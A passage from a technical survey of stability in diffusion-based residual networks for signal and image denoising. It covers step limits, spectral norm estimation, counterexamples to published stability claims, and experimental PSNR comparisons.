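The block multiplies a small change in $d$ by the derivative of this expression, $1 - 2\tau\Phi'(d)$. The slope $\Phi'$ is lowest, at $-0.446$, when $d = \sqrt3\,\lambda \approx 1.73\,\lambda$. There, one block stretches a perturbation by a factor of 1.22, which equals the bound $1 + \tau m\|K\|_2^2$. For example, with $\lambda = 10$ grey levels, differences of 17.3 and 17.4 become about 15.36 and 15.49. The gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.122, even though both differences shrink.

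The stretching continues from block to block as long as $d$ is greater than $\lambda$. In continuous time, we can calculate the total effect exactly. The difference satisfies $d' = -2\Phi(d)$, where the prime denotes the time derivative, and a small perturbation $\delta$ of it satisfies

$$\delta' = -2\Phi'(d)\,\delta.$$

By the chain rule, $\Phi(d)$ satisfies the same equation as $\delta$. Their ratio is therefore constant, and the total gain up to time $T$ is

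$$\frac{\delta(T)}{\delta(0)} = \frac{\Phi\big(d(T)\big)}{\Phi\big(d(0)\big)}.$$

If the difference falls from $3\lambda$ to $\lambda$, the gain is $e^4/3 \approx 18.2$. This takes until time 6.87, or about 27.5 steps of length $\tfrac14$.

A run of the discrete network confirms the result. The gain in the table's third column is the product of the factors $1 - 2\tau\Phi'(d)$ over all blocks so far.

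| Blocks | Difference $d/\lambda$ | Gain in the discrete network | Continuous formula at the same $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 2.36 | 4.15 | 4.34 |
| 25 | 1.86 | 9.11 | 9.84 |
| 29 | 0.97 | 18.5 | 18.2 |

After 29 blocks, initial differences of $3\lambda$ and $3.001\lambda$ have become about $0.971\lambda$ and $0.989\lambda$. A larger perturbation has a visible effect. With $\lambda = 10$, edges of 30 and 31 grey levels fall to 9.7 and 22.1 respectively, so a change of one grey level in the input changes the height of the output edge by more than 12. Throughout the run, the values stay in range, the norm falls and no new sign changes appear.

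Worst-case bounds greatly overestimate the gain here. If every block stretched the perturbation by 1.22, the gain after 29 blocks would be about 344. The true gain is much smaller because the edge spends only a few blocks near the steepest part of the falling flux. For continuous networks, Ehrhardt and colleagues derive a general bound of $e^{\nu t}$, where $\nu$ measures how fast two solutions can move apart. In the two-pixel example, $\nu = 0.893$, so the bound at time 6.87 is about 460, while the true gain is 18.2.

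Running more blocks eventually reduces this gain, because below $\lambda$ the flux rises with $d$ and perturbations shrink. But larger edges reach their maximum gain later. An edge that starts at $4\lambda$ has a gain of about 452 when it reaches $\lambda$, after roughly 440 blocks. Theorem 2 holds at every depth, but no single finite Lipschitz constant is valid for all depths.

Perturbations can grow faster in longer signals than in two-pixel ones. On a long ramp where neighbouring samples differ by $\sqrt3\,\lambda$, one block multiplies a tiny zigzag perturbation by about 1.45. Ten blocks magnify it roughly 40 times, as long as it remains tiny and the effects of the ramp's ends have not reached it.

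### What the literature makes of the difference

Alt and colleagues describe the results of Ruthotto and Haber and others as similar to Theorem 2, and present it as an advantage that their own result needs no monotonicity condition. In 2020, they had also called range and sign stability stricter than the stability that Ruthotto and Haber prove. Range stability does rule out overshoots that Euclidean stability allows. But Ruthotto and Haber's theorem limits the distance between two outputs, which neither range stability nor sign stability does, so dropping the monotonicity condition gives up that guarantee.

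A brief literature search found no published paper that points out this gap in Theorem 2, though one may exist. The distinction between bounded output and small change in output is already in the literature. *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants* (2018) bounds the size of one signal and the distance between two signals in separate parts of a theorem, and the bound on one signal contains an extra constant that depends on the biases. Ehrhardt and colleagues likewise distinguish nonexpansiveness from other meanings of stability, such as convergence to an equilibrium or well-behaved gradients during training.

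It is easy to slip from one input to two, and Ruthotto and Haber do so themselves in their Theorem 2. This theorem concerns a *second-order* network, which follows the equation

$$\frac{d^2Y}{dt^2} = -K^\top\sigma(KY)$$

and starts at rest. They assume only that $|\sigma(x)| \le |x|$, bound the energy of one solution, and then apply this bound to the difference between two starting signals. But for a nonlinear $\sigma$, the difference between two solutions is generally not a solution.

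A counterexample exists even when the state is a single number. With $K = 1$ and $\sigma = \tanh$, the solution swings like a pendulum, and larger swings take longer, so two solutions with slightly different starting values drift out of step. However close they start, they are eventually almost two amplitudes apart, so no constant $M$ can hold for all running times. Each solution still stays within its initial amplitude. The error doesn't affect Ruthotto and Haber's Theorem 1, whose proof compares two solutions from the beginning.

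### The case for nonmonotone activation functions

The strongest reason to accept a nonmonotone activation is that it can sharpen edges, which no nonexpansive diffusion filter can do. The largest difference between a signal and a copy shifted by one sample is the largest jump between neighbours. If a filter treats all positions alike, shifting its input by one sample shifts its output by one sample. If it is also nonexpansive in the maximum norm, the largest jump cannot grow. Mirroring the signal at its ends makes this argument exact. A filter that makes the steepest part of an edge steeper must therefore move some pair of inputs further apart.

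A similar conclusion holds in the Euclidean norm, where the sum of the squared jumps cannot grow. Sharpening $(0, 1, 9, 10)$ to $(0, 0.5, 9.5, 10)$ raises this sum from 66 to 81.5, so a nonexpansive filter of this kind cannot do it. This conflict between sharpening and nonexpansiveness does not depend on the network or the proof.

Alt and colleagues argue for nonmonotone activations on practical grounds, citing the better denoising results of nonmonotone fluxes in classical diffusion. They propose that networks should learn their activation functions just as they learn their filters. They could also point out that the discrete filter is well-posed, so its output depends continuously on its input, although the gain in the two-pixel example is 18 after 29 blocks.

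How much this gain matters depends on the perturbation. In nearly flat regions, the block smooths small random noise. For two almost equal pixels, each block with $\tau = \tfrac14$ halves the difference. Small perturbations are more dangerous when the input has edges somewhat above $\lambda$, because the filter may either keep or flatten them. A nonmonotone network may therefore remove random noise well on average but still be vulnerable to an adversary who perturbs the signal at those edges.

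Some blocks can also expand distances if others shrink them enough to compensate. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) gives a condition for this in continuous time. Suppose one part of the network expands distances at a rate of at most $\ell$ for a time $s$, and another shrinks them at a rate of at least $\mu$ for a time $t$. The combination is nonexpansive if $\ell s \le \mu t$.

On two pixels, adding a linear diffusion block of the same step size after the Perona–Malik block reduces the largest gain from 1.22 to 0.61. But the linear block also halves the contrast that the Perona–Malik block preserved. With $\lambda = 10$, the first block reduces a difference of 17.3 between the pixels to 15.4, and the second reduces it to 7.7.

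## Learned filters, several channels and the rest of the network

Training can replace the difference filter in a diffusion block with almost any other filter. A symmetric residual network with such filters keeps norm stability under the step limit $\tau \le 2/(L\|K\|_2^2)$, and under the same limit it stays nonexpansive if the activation is monotone. It generally loses range and sign stability.

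The filter $(1, -2, 1)$, which takes second differences, is enough to break both. It is a natural choice, and Alt and colleagues note that it leads to a one-dimensional version of a known fourth-order diffusion model. Take a linear activation, a spike of height 10 in a long row of zeros, and $\tau = \tfrac1{16}$, half the Euclidean limit. One block produces

$$(-0.625,\ 2.5,\ 6.25,\ 2.5,\ -0.625).$$

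The norm falls from 10 to about 7.2, but two samples drop below the original range and two sign changes appear. A smaller step doesn't prevent this, because the outermost samples are $-10\tau$ for every $\tau$. They are negative because the first and last filter weights have the same sign.

The filter $(-1, 0, 1)$ compares samples two places apart. When $\tau$ is small enough, each output is still a weighted mean of old values, so it stays within their range. But with $\tau = \tfrac14$, the filter turns the spike $(0, 0, 10, 0, 0)$ into $(2.5, 0, 5, 0, 2.5)$. If we subtract 1 from both signals, the first changes sign twice and the second four times.

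The outer filter must still be the negative transpose of the inner one. For a single channel, this means mirroring the filter and flipping its sign, so $(a, b, c)$ becomes $-(c, b, a)$. With several channels, the transpose also swaps input and output channels, so the filter from channel 1 to channel 2 is used, mirrored and with its sign flipped, from channel 2 to channel 1. Tying the two filters together halves the number of filter weights. If the outer filter is trained separately, only the general bound $(1+\varepsilon)^K$ for residual networks still applies.

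### Keeping the step limit during training

The step limit depends on the spectral norm of $K$, which changes with every training update. For a single channel, Alt and colleagues divide the filters by the largest absolute row sum of $K$, so that $\|K\|_2 \le 1$ and the limit becomes $\tau \le 2/L$. They justify this with Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds eigenvalues. The spectral norm of a nonsymmetric matrix can be larger than the absolute values of all its eigenvalues, so the theorem alone does not prove that $\|K\|_2 \le 1$.

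The rule still holds for a convolution that treats samples beyond the border as zero. The squared spectral norm of any matrix is at most its largest absolute row sum times its largest absolute column sum, and here neither exceeds the sum of the absolute filter weights. The rule can fail with mirrored borders. For example, if a filter copies each sample's left neighbour and the first sample copies itself, every row of $K$ sums to 1, but the first column contains two ones, so $\|K\|_2^2 = 2$.

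The row sum can also overestimate the spectral norm. For the filter $(1, 1, -1)$, the row sum is 3, while the spectral norm is at most $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so the rule allows only about five ninths of the permissible step.

*Power iteration* estimates the spectral norm itself, and needs only the ability to apply the filter and its transpose:

1. Start with a random vector $v$.
2. Apply $K^\top$ to $v$ and scale the result to length 1. Call it $u$.
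3. Apply $K$ to $u$. The length of the result is the current estimate of $\|K\|_2$.
4. Scale this result to length 1, use it as the new $v$, and repeat from step 2.

For example, let $K$ add to each sample its right neighbour, if it has one, in a signal of two samples, so that $(u_1, u_2)$ becomes $(u_1 + u_2,\, u_2)$. Starting from $v = (1, 0)$, the estimates are 1.581, 1.617 and 1.618, and the true value is about 1.618. Convergence is slower if $K$ stretches two directions almost equally.

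Sherry and colleagues run 1,000 iterations before training and then one per update, each time starting from the previous vectors. The filters change little between updates, so one iteration can keep the estimate accurate. In their image classifier, the extra iteration took 5 milliseconds, compared with 20 for a forward and backward pass at the start of training. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, because it is the length of $Ku$ for one particular $u$ of length 1, so a strict guarantee requires a more careful computation after training.

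One can use the estimate to shrink the filters after each update, which is called *spectral normalisation*. The shrinking and the updates may then work against each other. Sherry and colleagues leave the filters alone and split the step. If a block has total step $\tau$, it takes

$$N = \Big\lceil \frac{\tau L\,\|K\|_2^2}{2} \Big\rceil$$

steps of length $\tau/N$, all with the same filter. With $\tau = L = 1$ and $\|K\|_2 = 3$, the block takes five steps of length 0.2. Rounding up usually leaves some slack, which can absorb a small error in the estimated norm.

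This adaptive method makes the network deeper as its filters grow, without adding parameters. The classifier went from 15 steps to as many as 63, which lengthened a forward pass from 6 to 26 milliseconds. Sherry and colleagues argue that the depth should not grow indefinitely, because training also penalises large weights.

### The rule for several channels

With $C$ channels, $K$ consists of $C \times C$ blocks, one for each pair of input and output channels. Alt and colleagues propose rescaling each block as in the single-channel case and then dividing the whole matrix by $\sqrt C$, which they say ensures $\|K\|_2^2 \le 1$.

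A case with two channels contradicts this. Let each of the four filters have the single weight 1, so that every block already has norm 1. At each position, the rule gives

$$K = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|K\|_2^2 = 2.$$

With a ReLU activation and $\tau = 2$, which the rule permits, one block turns the channel values $(1, 1)$ into $(-3, -3)$. The norm triples, so even norm stability fails. The example is plausible because the multichannel networks of Alt and colleagues begin by copying the input into every channel, which produces the kind of signal that this $K$ stretches most.

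For $C$ channels, the same construction gives a squared norm of $C$, or 16 for the 16 channels used in the experiments. Dividing by $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$ always keeps the norm at most 1, because a matrix of $C \times C$ blocks, each with norm at most 1, has norm at most $C$. If every block is a single weight of $1$ or $-1$, dividing by $\sqrt C$ is enough only when the rows are orthogonal.

The theorem is unaffected because it uses the true norm of $K$. A network trained with the $\sqrt C$ rule may violate the limit, depending on its filters, and one can check this by running power iteration on the whole matrix.

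### Averaged networks

To make plug-and-play methods converge, a denoiser should be not just nonexpansive but averaged, that is, of the form $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Id} + \alpha T$ with $T$ nonexpansive and $0 < \alpha < 1$. Write $\beta = L\|K\|_2^2$. Sherry and colleagues prove that a symmetric block with a monotone activation is averaged with parameter $\alpha$ if

$$\tau\beta \le 2\alpha.$$

Any step strictly below the usual limit therefore makes the block averaged. A chain of $m$ such blocks is averaged too, but its parameter is closer to 1. If each block has parameter $a$, the theorem they use gives

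$$\alpha = \frac{m}{m - 1 + 1/a}.$$

Ten blocks with $a = 0.9$ give $\alpha \approx 0.989$. Guaranteeing a chosen $\alpha$ for the whole network requires $a \le \alpha/(m(1-\alpha) + \alpha)$ in each block, so the step has to shrink like $1/m$. For $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the condition is $\tau\beta \le 0.18$ with 10 blocks and $\tau\beta \le 0.02$ with 100.

A sequence of projections in the plane shows why the step has to shrink. A block with a linear activation, a single filter row of length 1 and $\tau = 1$ projects every point onto a line and is averaged with $a = \tfrac12$. If the line turns by $18°$ from one block to the next, then after ten blocks a point on the starting line has turned by $180°$ and become $-0.61$ times itself. With 100 blocks and turns of $1.8°$, the factor is $-0.95$. As the number of blocks grows, the chain approaches $x \mapsto -x$ on the starting line, which is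 nonexpansive but not averaged.

The total diffusion time $m\tau$ therefore stays below $2\alpha/((1-\alpha)\beta)$, however many blocks there are. For difference filters with $h = L = 1$, $\beta$ is about 4, so $\alpha = \tfrac12$ limits the total time to about 0.5, and $\alpha = 0.9$ limits it to about 4.5. Classical diffusion filters often use much longer diffusion times.

There are two ways around this. Convergence requires only some $\alpha$ below 1, so a fixed-depth network with a little slack in every block meets the condition, though its iterates may converge slowly. Sherry and colleagues also point out that one can use $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Id} + \alpha\,\Xi$ for any nonexpansive network $\Xi$, with steps that do not depend on the depth.

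Steps of $1/n$ also arise when one treats a network with $n$ layers as an approximation to a differential equation over a fixed time. In *Deep Limits of Residual Neural Networks*, Thorpe and van Gennip (2019) assume a constant width and penalise differences between the weights of neighbouring layers. As $n$ grows, the optimal weights then converge, at least along a subsequence, to optimal weights for the differential equation. Their layers, $x + \tfrac1n\sigma(Kx + b)$, have no outer filter, so this convergence does not make them nonexpansive.

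### Other time schemes

The step limit makes the explicit scheme slow. Sherry and colleagues show that Heun's method and the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which are also explicit but more accurate, are nonexpansive under the same limit. Heun's method evaluates the correction twice per step and the Runge–Kutta method four times, so both need more computation without allowing longer steps.

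The Du Fort–Frankel scheme removes the limit on $\tau$ by also using the signal before last. With a constant $\gamma > 0$, Alt and colleagues write it as

$$u^{k+1} = w\Big(u^k - \frac{1}{2\gamma}K^\top\Phi(Ku^k)\Big) + (1 - w)\,u^{k-1}, \qquad w = \frac{4\tau\gamma}{1 + 2\tau\gamma}.$$

The bracket is an ordinary diffusion block with step $1/(2\gamma)$. For $w > 1$, the scheme extrapolates from the old signal $u^{k-1}$ past the result of this block. This corresponds to a second skip connection in the network. If $\tau$ is too large, the scheme instead approximates a nonlinear variant of the telegrapher's equation. Alt and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because training may show that this equation is more useful.

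They also give a stability proof that requires $\gamma \ge L/4$ when $\|K\|_2 \le 1$. The proof combines the two latest signals into one long vector, writes a step as a matrix times this vector, and shows that no eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value. This would prove norm stability if the matrix were symmetric, as it is for the explicit scheme. But the matrix here is not symmetric, and a nonsymmetric matrix can lengthen vectors even if all its eigenvalues are small. The matrix also changes from step to step, and the product of two different matrices with small eigenvalues can have a large eigenvalue.

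The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this matters when each block has its own filter. Let the signal be a single number, with a linear activation, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\tau = 10$. The filter is one weight, whose square alternates between 1 and 0.1 from block to block. Every step satisfies the condition, and all eigenvalues have absolute value 0.85. Starting from $u^{-1} = u^0 = 1$, the signal becomes

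$$-1.9,\quad -3.4,\quad 5.2,\quad 9.8,\quad -14.9,\quad -28.3,$$

and continues to grow by a factor of about 2.9 every two blocks. For linear diffusion with one fixed filter, the eigenvalue argument does rule out unlimited growth. It does not establish stability for networks whose filters vary, which Alt and colleagues also train.

*Fast semi-iterative* schemes extrapolate in the same way, but their weights $w$ change within a cycle, taking the prescribed values $\tfrac23, \tfrac65, \tfrac{10}7, \dots$. A cycle of $n$ steps covers the time $n(n+1)\tau/3$, so ten steps reach about $37\tau$ instead of $10\tau$. Alt and colleagues let training choose the weights between 0 and 2, and say that no stability theory exists for learned weights. At the upper end of that interval, the values can grow without bound. For example, with $w = 2$, a single filter weight of 1, a linear activation and the largest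 explicit step, $\tau = 2$, two starting values of 1 lead to $-3, 5, -7, 9$ and so on.

An implicit step seems the natural remedy, as it is nonexpansive for every $\tau$ if the activation is monotone. But each step has to solve

$$u^{k+1} = u^k - \tau K^\top\Phi(Ku^{k+1}).$$

Alt and colleagues solve the equation by *fixed-point iteration*, which inserts the current guess for $u^{k+1}$ on the right-hand side, computes a new guess and repeats. Each iteration is a network layer, and $u^k$ feeds into every layer, as in a recurrent network. The standard convergence proof requires $\tau L\|K\|_2^2 < 1$, which is half the explicit limit, so this method gives up the main advantage of the implicit step. For a single number, with $K = 1$ and $\Phi(r) = r$, a step of $\tau = 2$ from $u^k = 1$ should give $\tfrac13$, but the guesses $1, -1, 3, -5, 11$ move further and further from it.

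Sherry and colleagues note that the exact implicit step is easy to compute only for special filters, such as those with certain orthogonality properties. Such properties are hard to enforce for convolutions.

### From input to output

Blocks add a correction to their input, so they cannot change the number of channels or the size of an image. Other layers have to do that, and the block theorems do not cover them. The classifier of Sherry and colleagues passes 32 by 32 pixel colour images through three stages, each with a convolution that adds channels, average pooling, and a chain of symmetric blocks. It then averages each channel over all remaining pixels and computes ten class scores with a linear layer.

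| Layer | Largest stretch |
|---|---|
| Three channel-raising convolutions | $a_1, a_2, a_3$, with no stated limit |
| Three average poolings over 2 by 2 pixels | $\tfrac12$ each |
| Three chains of symmetric blocks | at most 1 each |
| Average over the last 4 by 4 pixels | $\tfrac14$ |
| Final linear layer | $b$, with no stated limit |

Multiplying these gives a Lipschitz bound of $a_1a_2a_3b/32$ for the whole classifier. The symmetric blocks prevent this bound from growing with depth, but by themselves they do not make the classifier nonexpansive. For example, if the four uncontrolled norms were all 4, the bound would be 8.

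For denoisers, it is easier to extend the stability guarantee to the whole network. Sherry and colleagues append 61 channels of zeros to the three colour channels and drop the added channels at the end. Both operations have norm 1, so the whole denoiser is nonexpansive, and it is an averaged operator if the blocks are. Alt and colleagues copy a signal into $C$ channels, which multiplies distances by $\sqrt C$. At the end they average the channels, an operation with norm $1/\sqrt C$, so the two factors cancel.

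A learned layer can also change the number of channels without stretching distances if its matrix is semi-orthogonal, meaning that its rows or columns are orthonormal. Luo and colleagues prove that such a matrix has Lipschitz constant 1 and describe ways to compute such matrices. Björck's method, in its simplest form, repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W\big(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\big)$. For a single weight of 0.8, this gives 0.944 and then 0.995. However, joining the outputs of two nonexpansive branches as separate channels can stretch distances by up to $\sqrt2$.

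Pooling rarely amplifies perturbations. Average pooling shrinks distances, and max-pooling has Lipschitz constant 1 if its windows do not overlap. But with 3-by-3 windows placed two pixels apart, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows, which raises the constant to 2.

Normalisation layers are more dangerous for stability. In a trained network, *batch normalisation* divides each channel by a stored standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the stored value is 0.1 and the factor is 1, it stretches distances in that channel tenfold. Other normalisation layers compute the standard deviation from the input itself, so they can magnify the difference between two almost equal samples by an arbitrarily large factor. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but possibly still large. Alt and colleagues leave batch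 normalisation out of their networks.

U-nets process an image at several resolutions. They shrink the signal, process it on a coarse grid, enlarge the result and add it to the fine signal. Even if every part is nonexpansive, this sum can double the distance between two signals, as it does for constant signals when the coarse layers change nothing. Alt and colleagues show that a U-net can carry out a multigrid method, which solves an equation on several grids. This U-net adds only the change made on the coarse grid, so an unchanged coarse signal contributes nothing. The paper does not prove a stability theorem for U-nets.

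### Blocks with several inner layers

The correction in a symmetric block has only one activation layer, whereas standard residual blocks often have more. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, construct modules of the form $x \mapsto Ax + Bw_n$, where

$$w_1 = \sigma(C_1x + b_1), \qquad w_j = \sigma(C_jw_{j-1} + b_j).$$

They work with the same kind of matrix inequality as LipSDP. Suppose the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1. If its argument changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta w$, then $\Delta w\,(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$. For a module with one inner layer and only single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in place of $A$, $B$ and $C_1$, nonexpansiveness follows if some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

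$$\Delta x^2 - (a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta w)^2 - 2\lambda\,\Delta w\,(c\,\Delta x - \Delta w) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } \Delta x, \Delta w.$$

The negative transpose follows from this inequality. With a full skip connection, $a = 1$, the $\Delta x^2$ terms cancel. The inequality can then hold only if the mixed term $-2(b + \lambda c)\,\Delta x\,\Delta w$ vanishes, so $b = -\lambda c$. This leaves $(2\lambda - \lambda^2c^2)\,\Delta w^2 \ge 0$, or $\lambda \le 2/c^2$. The result is the symmetric block with its usual step limit, and the same calculation works for matrices. The method cannot certify any other nonexpansive block with a full skip connection and one inner layer.

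With two inner layers, even the symmetric solution no longer works. $\Delta x$ has a mixed term with each activation layer, and both terms must vanish, which forces $c_1 = b = 0$. The certificate therefore fails for $x - \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, even though the function is nonexpansive and its second ReLU changes nothing.

Juston and colleagues avoid this by weakening the skip connection so that $\|A\|_2$ is smaller than the target Lipschitz constant, which leaves a margin for the other matrices. They factorise the matrix in the inequality into triangular and block-diagonal parts, and choose the weights layer by layer so that each diagonal block is positive. Training updates unrestricted matrices $W$, and formulas such as $W(I + W^\top W)^{-1/2}$ turn them into matrices of norm below 1. For example, a single weight of 3 becomes 0.949. Every update therefore produces a valid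 network without power iteration.

The weaker skip connection is a drawback in deep networks. If $\|A\|_2 = 0.95$ in each of 50 modules, the skip connections alone transmit at most 8% of the input's original strength. The explicit formulas assume activation slopes between 0 and 1. The general inequality allows negative slopes but then requires an even smaller $A$, so a Perona–Malik activation would need a weaker skip connection or a larger Lipschitz constant.

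### Images and anisotropic diffusion

For images, $K$ can stack horizontal and vertical differences. Its squared norm is then just below $8/h^2$, compared with $4/h^2$ in one dimension, so the step limit halves to $\tau \le h^2/(4L)$. The Euclidean theorems still apply if the activation acts on each difference separately.

Perona–Malik diffusion for images instead uses the size of the whole gradient, so one diffusivity multiplies both differences at a pixel. The norm stability proof still holds because these diffusivities form a nonnegative diagonal matrix. The nonexpansiveness proof also holds if the flux rises with the size of the gradient, because the correction is then still the gradient of a convex function.

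*Anisotropic* diffusion smooths more strongly in some directions than in others, for example more along an edge than across it. It replaces the diffusivity at each pixel with a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix called the diffusion tensor. Norm stability still holds if the tensor has no negative eigenvalues and $\tau$ stays within the bound set by the largest one. But edge-enhancing diffusion computes the tensor from a blurred copy of the image, so its correction is generally no longer the gradient of a convex function, and the proof of nonexpansiveness fails even for a rising flux.

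Range stability depends on how one discretises the tensor. Smoothing along only one diagonal, with forward differences, is equivalent to using a filter with weight $-2$ at a pixel and weight 1 at its right and lower neighbours. Because the two neighbours' weights have the same sign, range stability fails as it does for the second-difference filter. A bright pixel on a black background pushes a diagonal neighbour below zero for every step size.

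Alt and colleagues train a network for anisotropic diffusion, which fills in missing pixels. They build it from ordinary convolutional layers on three grids and train it to satisfy the diffusion equation, so the theorem for symmetric blocks does not apply to it.

### What nonexpansive residual networks can represent

A guarantee is of little use if it leaves only trivial functions. In 2023, Sherry and colleagues named approximation results for their networks as future work. One block with a ReLU activation already shows that these networks can do more than smooth. With $K = (-1\;\;1)$ and $\tau = 1$, the largest step allowed, the block computes

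$$(x, y) \mapsto \big(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x),\; y - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)\big) = \big(\max(x, y),\; \min(x, y)\big).$$

The block sorts two numbers, which gives their minimum and maximum. Every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a combination of maxima and minima of those pieces. A first layer can compute the pieces in separate channels, a chain of sorting blocks can combine them, and a last layer can select one channel. With enough channels and blocks, such a network can represent any of these functions exactly if it has a single output. Piecewise linear functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any nonexpansive function with a single output arbitrarily closely on a bounded region.

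The first layer in this construction may stretch distances. For $|x| = \max(x, -x)$, it maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$, which multiplies distances by $\sqrt2$. The whole network is nonexpansive, but the usual proof would not establish this because the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is $\sqrt2$.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation Theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that nonexpansive networks built from these explicit steps can approximate every single-output nonexpansive function on a bounded region if width and depth can both grow. They also show that a fixed width is enough if the blocks are separated by linear layers with limited norms.

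Symmetric blocks alone can produce every linear map from signals to signals whose matrix has norm at most 1. A block with a linear activation, one filter row of Euclidean length 1 and $\tau = 2$ reflects the signal, and a smaller step size $\tau$ shrinks it in one direction. Reflections generate all rotations, and combining rotations with shrinking gives all of these matrices. ReLU blocks can do the same on a bounded region if their biases are large enough to keep every unit switched on.

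Nonlinear denoisers are harder to approximate because they return a whole signal instead of one number. One could approximate each of the $n$ output samples with its own nonexpansive network, but the Lipschitz bound for the combined network would rise to $\sqrt n$, which is 16 for a signal of 256 samples. Approximation theorems of this kind also do not show that training will find suitable filters or that a network of practical size is large enough.

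## Denoising quality and stability in experiments

Trained nonexpansive networks can remove noise well, though usually somewhat less well than unconstrained ones. In published tests, the gap ranges from unnoticeable to more than 11 decibels (dB), depending mainly on the architecture. Most of these tests measure only how close the output is to the clean signal, not how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

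The decibel figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR). For values between 0 and 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}}.$$

Each additional decibel means about 21% less squared error.

### One-dimensional signals

In 2021, Alt and colleagues tested symmetric residual networks on artificial signals of 256 samples with values between 0 and 255. The signals consisted of straight segments separated by jumps, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 (a PSNR of about 28.1 dB). They trained the networks on 10,000 pairs of noisy and clean signals and tested them on another 1,000. Standard residual networks had two filters and two biases per block, while symmetric ones had one filter and no biases. All filters were three samples wide.

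The first networks had one channel and shared the same weights across all blocks. The symmetric networks did slightly worse than the standard ones with few blocks but caught up once they had enough. The activation function mattered more than the filter structure. ReLU networks were only slightly better than linear diffusion and hardly improved beyond three blocks. Charbonnier activations did much better, and Perona–Malik activations did best.

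Although the standard networks could learn any two filters, those with diffusion activations came close to the symmetric structure. With 20 blocks and a Perona–Malik activation, one network learned the inner filter $(0.922, -0.917, 0.006)$ and the outer filter $(0.051, 0.437, -0.489)$. The outer filter is close to half the negative transpose of the inner filter, which is $(-0.003, 0.459, -0.461)$. The weights of each filter add up to almost zero, so both are close to difference filters. The biases were tiny compared with the signal values.

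A rough calculation from these weights gives $\tau \approx 0.43$ for the diffusion step in each block. This is below the range-stability limit of 0.5 but above the sign-stability limit of 0.25. So unconstrained training produced something close to a range-stable filter, at least for a network this small.

Giving each block its own weights improved denoising. Alt and colleagues penalised differences between the parameters of neighbouring blocks, so that the filters changed smoothly with depth. A symmetric network with seven blocks and a Perona–Malik activation reached 37.08 dB, up from 36.51 dB with shared weights. However, no single-channel network clearly outperformed classical Perona–Malik diffusion.

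That changed with 16 channels. The table shows the results for symmetric networks with 20 blocks, without the smoothness penalty. The typical errors are calculated from the PSNR values.

| Activation | PSNR | Typical error per sample | Nonexpansive within the step limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 40.04 dB | 2.54 | yes |
| Charbonnier | 40.44 dB | 2.42 | yes |
| Perona–Malik | 40.88 dB | 2.30 | no proof, and false in general |

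The activation that denoises best is therefore the one without a guarantee of nonexpansiveness. Its squared error is about 10% lower than Charbonnier's. Even for the other two activations, the guarantee depends on the true spectral norm of the filters, and the $\sqrt C$ rule for several channels does not reliably limit that norm.

Alt and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to input perturbations, so the experiment cannot show how much stability is lost in gaining the extra 0.44 dB. High PSNR does imply some stability to random noise. Two noisy recordings of the same signal are about 226 apart in Euclidean distance. If each output has a typical error of 2.3 per sample, it lies about 37 from the clean signal, so the two outputs are at most about 74 apart. But two almost identical recordings could still produce outputs 74 apart. In the two-pixel example, edges slightly above the contrast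 parameter caused this kind of instability.

The wavelet experiment by Alt and Weickert also suggests that unstable behaviour accounts for only part of the gain. Letting the shrinkage function amplify coefficients improved the result by about 0.2 dB. Adapting the function to each wavelet level, which does not in itself break nonexpansiveness, then added 0.5 dB.

### Nonexpansive denoisers for photographs

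Sherry and colleagues tested their nonexpansive networks on BSDS500, a set of 500 colour photographs, using 200 for training and 200 for testing. They added strong Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 38 on the scale from 0 to 255. The networks had 64 channels and started with ten symmetric blocks. For comparison, they trained DnCNN without constraining its filters. DnCNN is a widely used denoising network that estimates the noise and subtracts it.

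On 2,000 noisy test images, the nonexpansive and unconstrained networks performed "basically on par". The nonexpansive network had 369,280 trainable parameters and DnCNN had 670,531. Both slightly outperformed total variation (TV) regularisation. Heun's method and the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method gave no better results than the simple explicit step, even though a training pass with them took up to five times as long.

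The adaptive step splitting made the simple network slower. Its depth grew from 10 to as many as 23 steps, and processing five images then took 84 milliseconds, compared with 45 for DnCNN and 1,447 for TV regularisation.

This result is encouraging because earlier nonexpansive networks matched DnCNN only after modifications that broke their guarantee. But the constraint may reduce denoising quality more than this result suggests. Sherry and colleagues attribute the small lead over TV to the high noise level, yet denoisers differ clearly in other tests at similar levels. The lead may also be small because DnCNN did not reach its full potential with 200 training images and 40,000 training steps.

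### What the constraint costs

Shukla and Nair (2026) give a more detailed comparison in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*. They trained all the networks on the same photographs and tested them on CBSD68, a set of 68 colour images. The table adds the PSNR of the noisy images, calculated from the noise level.

| Denoiser | Noise 15 | Noise 25 | Noise 50 |
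|---|---|---|---|
| None (noisy image) | 24.61 | 20.17 | 14.15 |
| DnCNN with normalised layers and ReLU | 24.84 | 22.54 | 19.76 |
| D-FBS, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network | 30.12 | 27.54 | 23.87 |
| Shukla and Nair | 32.74 | 29.78 | 25.61 |
| DnCNN, unconstrained | 33.63 | 30.72 | 26.52 |
| Restormer, unconstrained | 33.85 | 30.90 | 26.65 |

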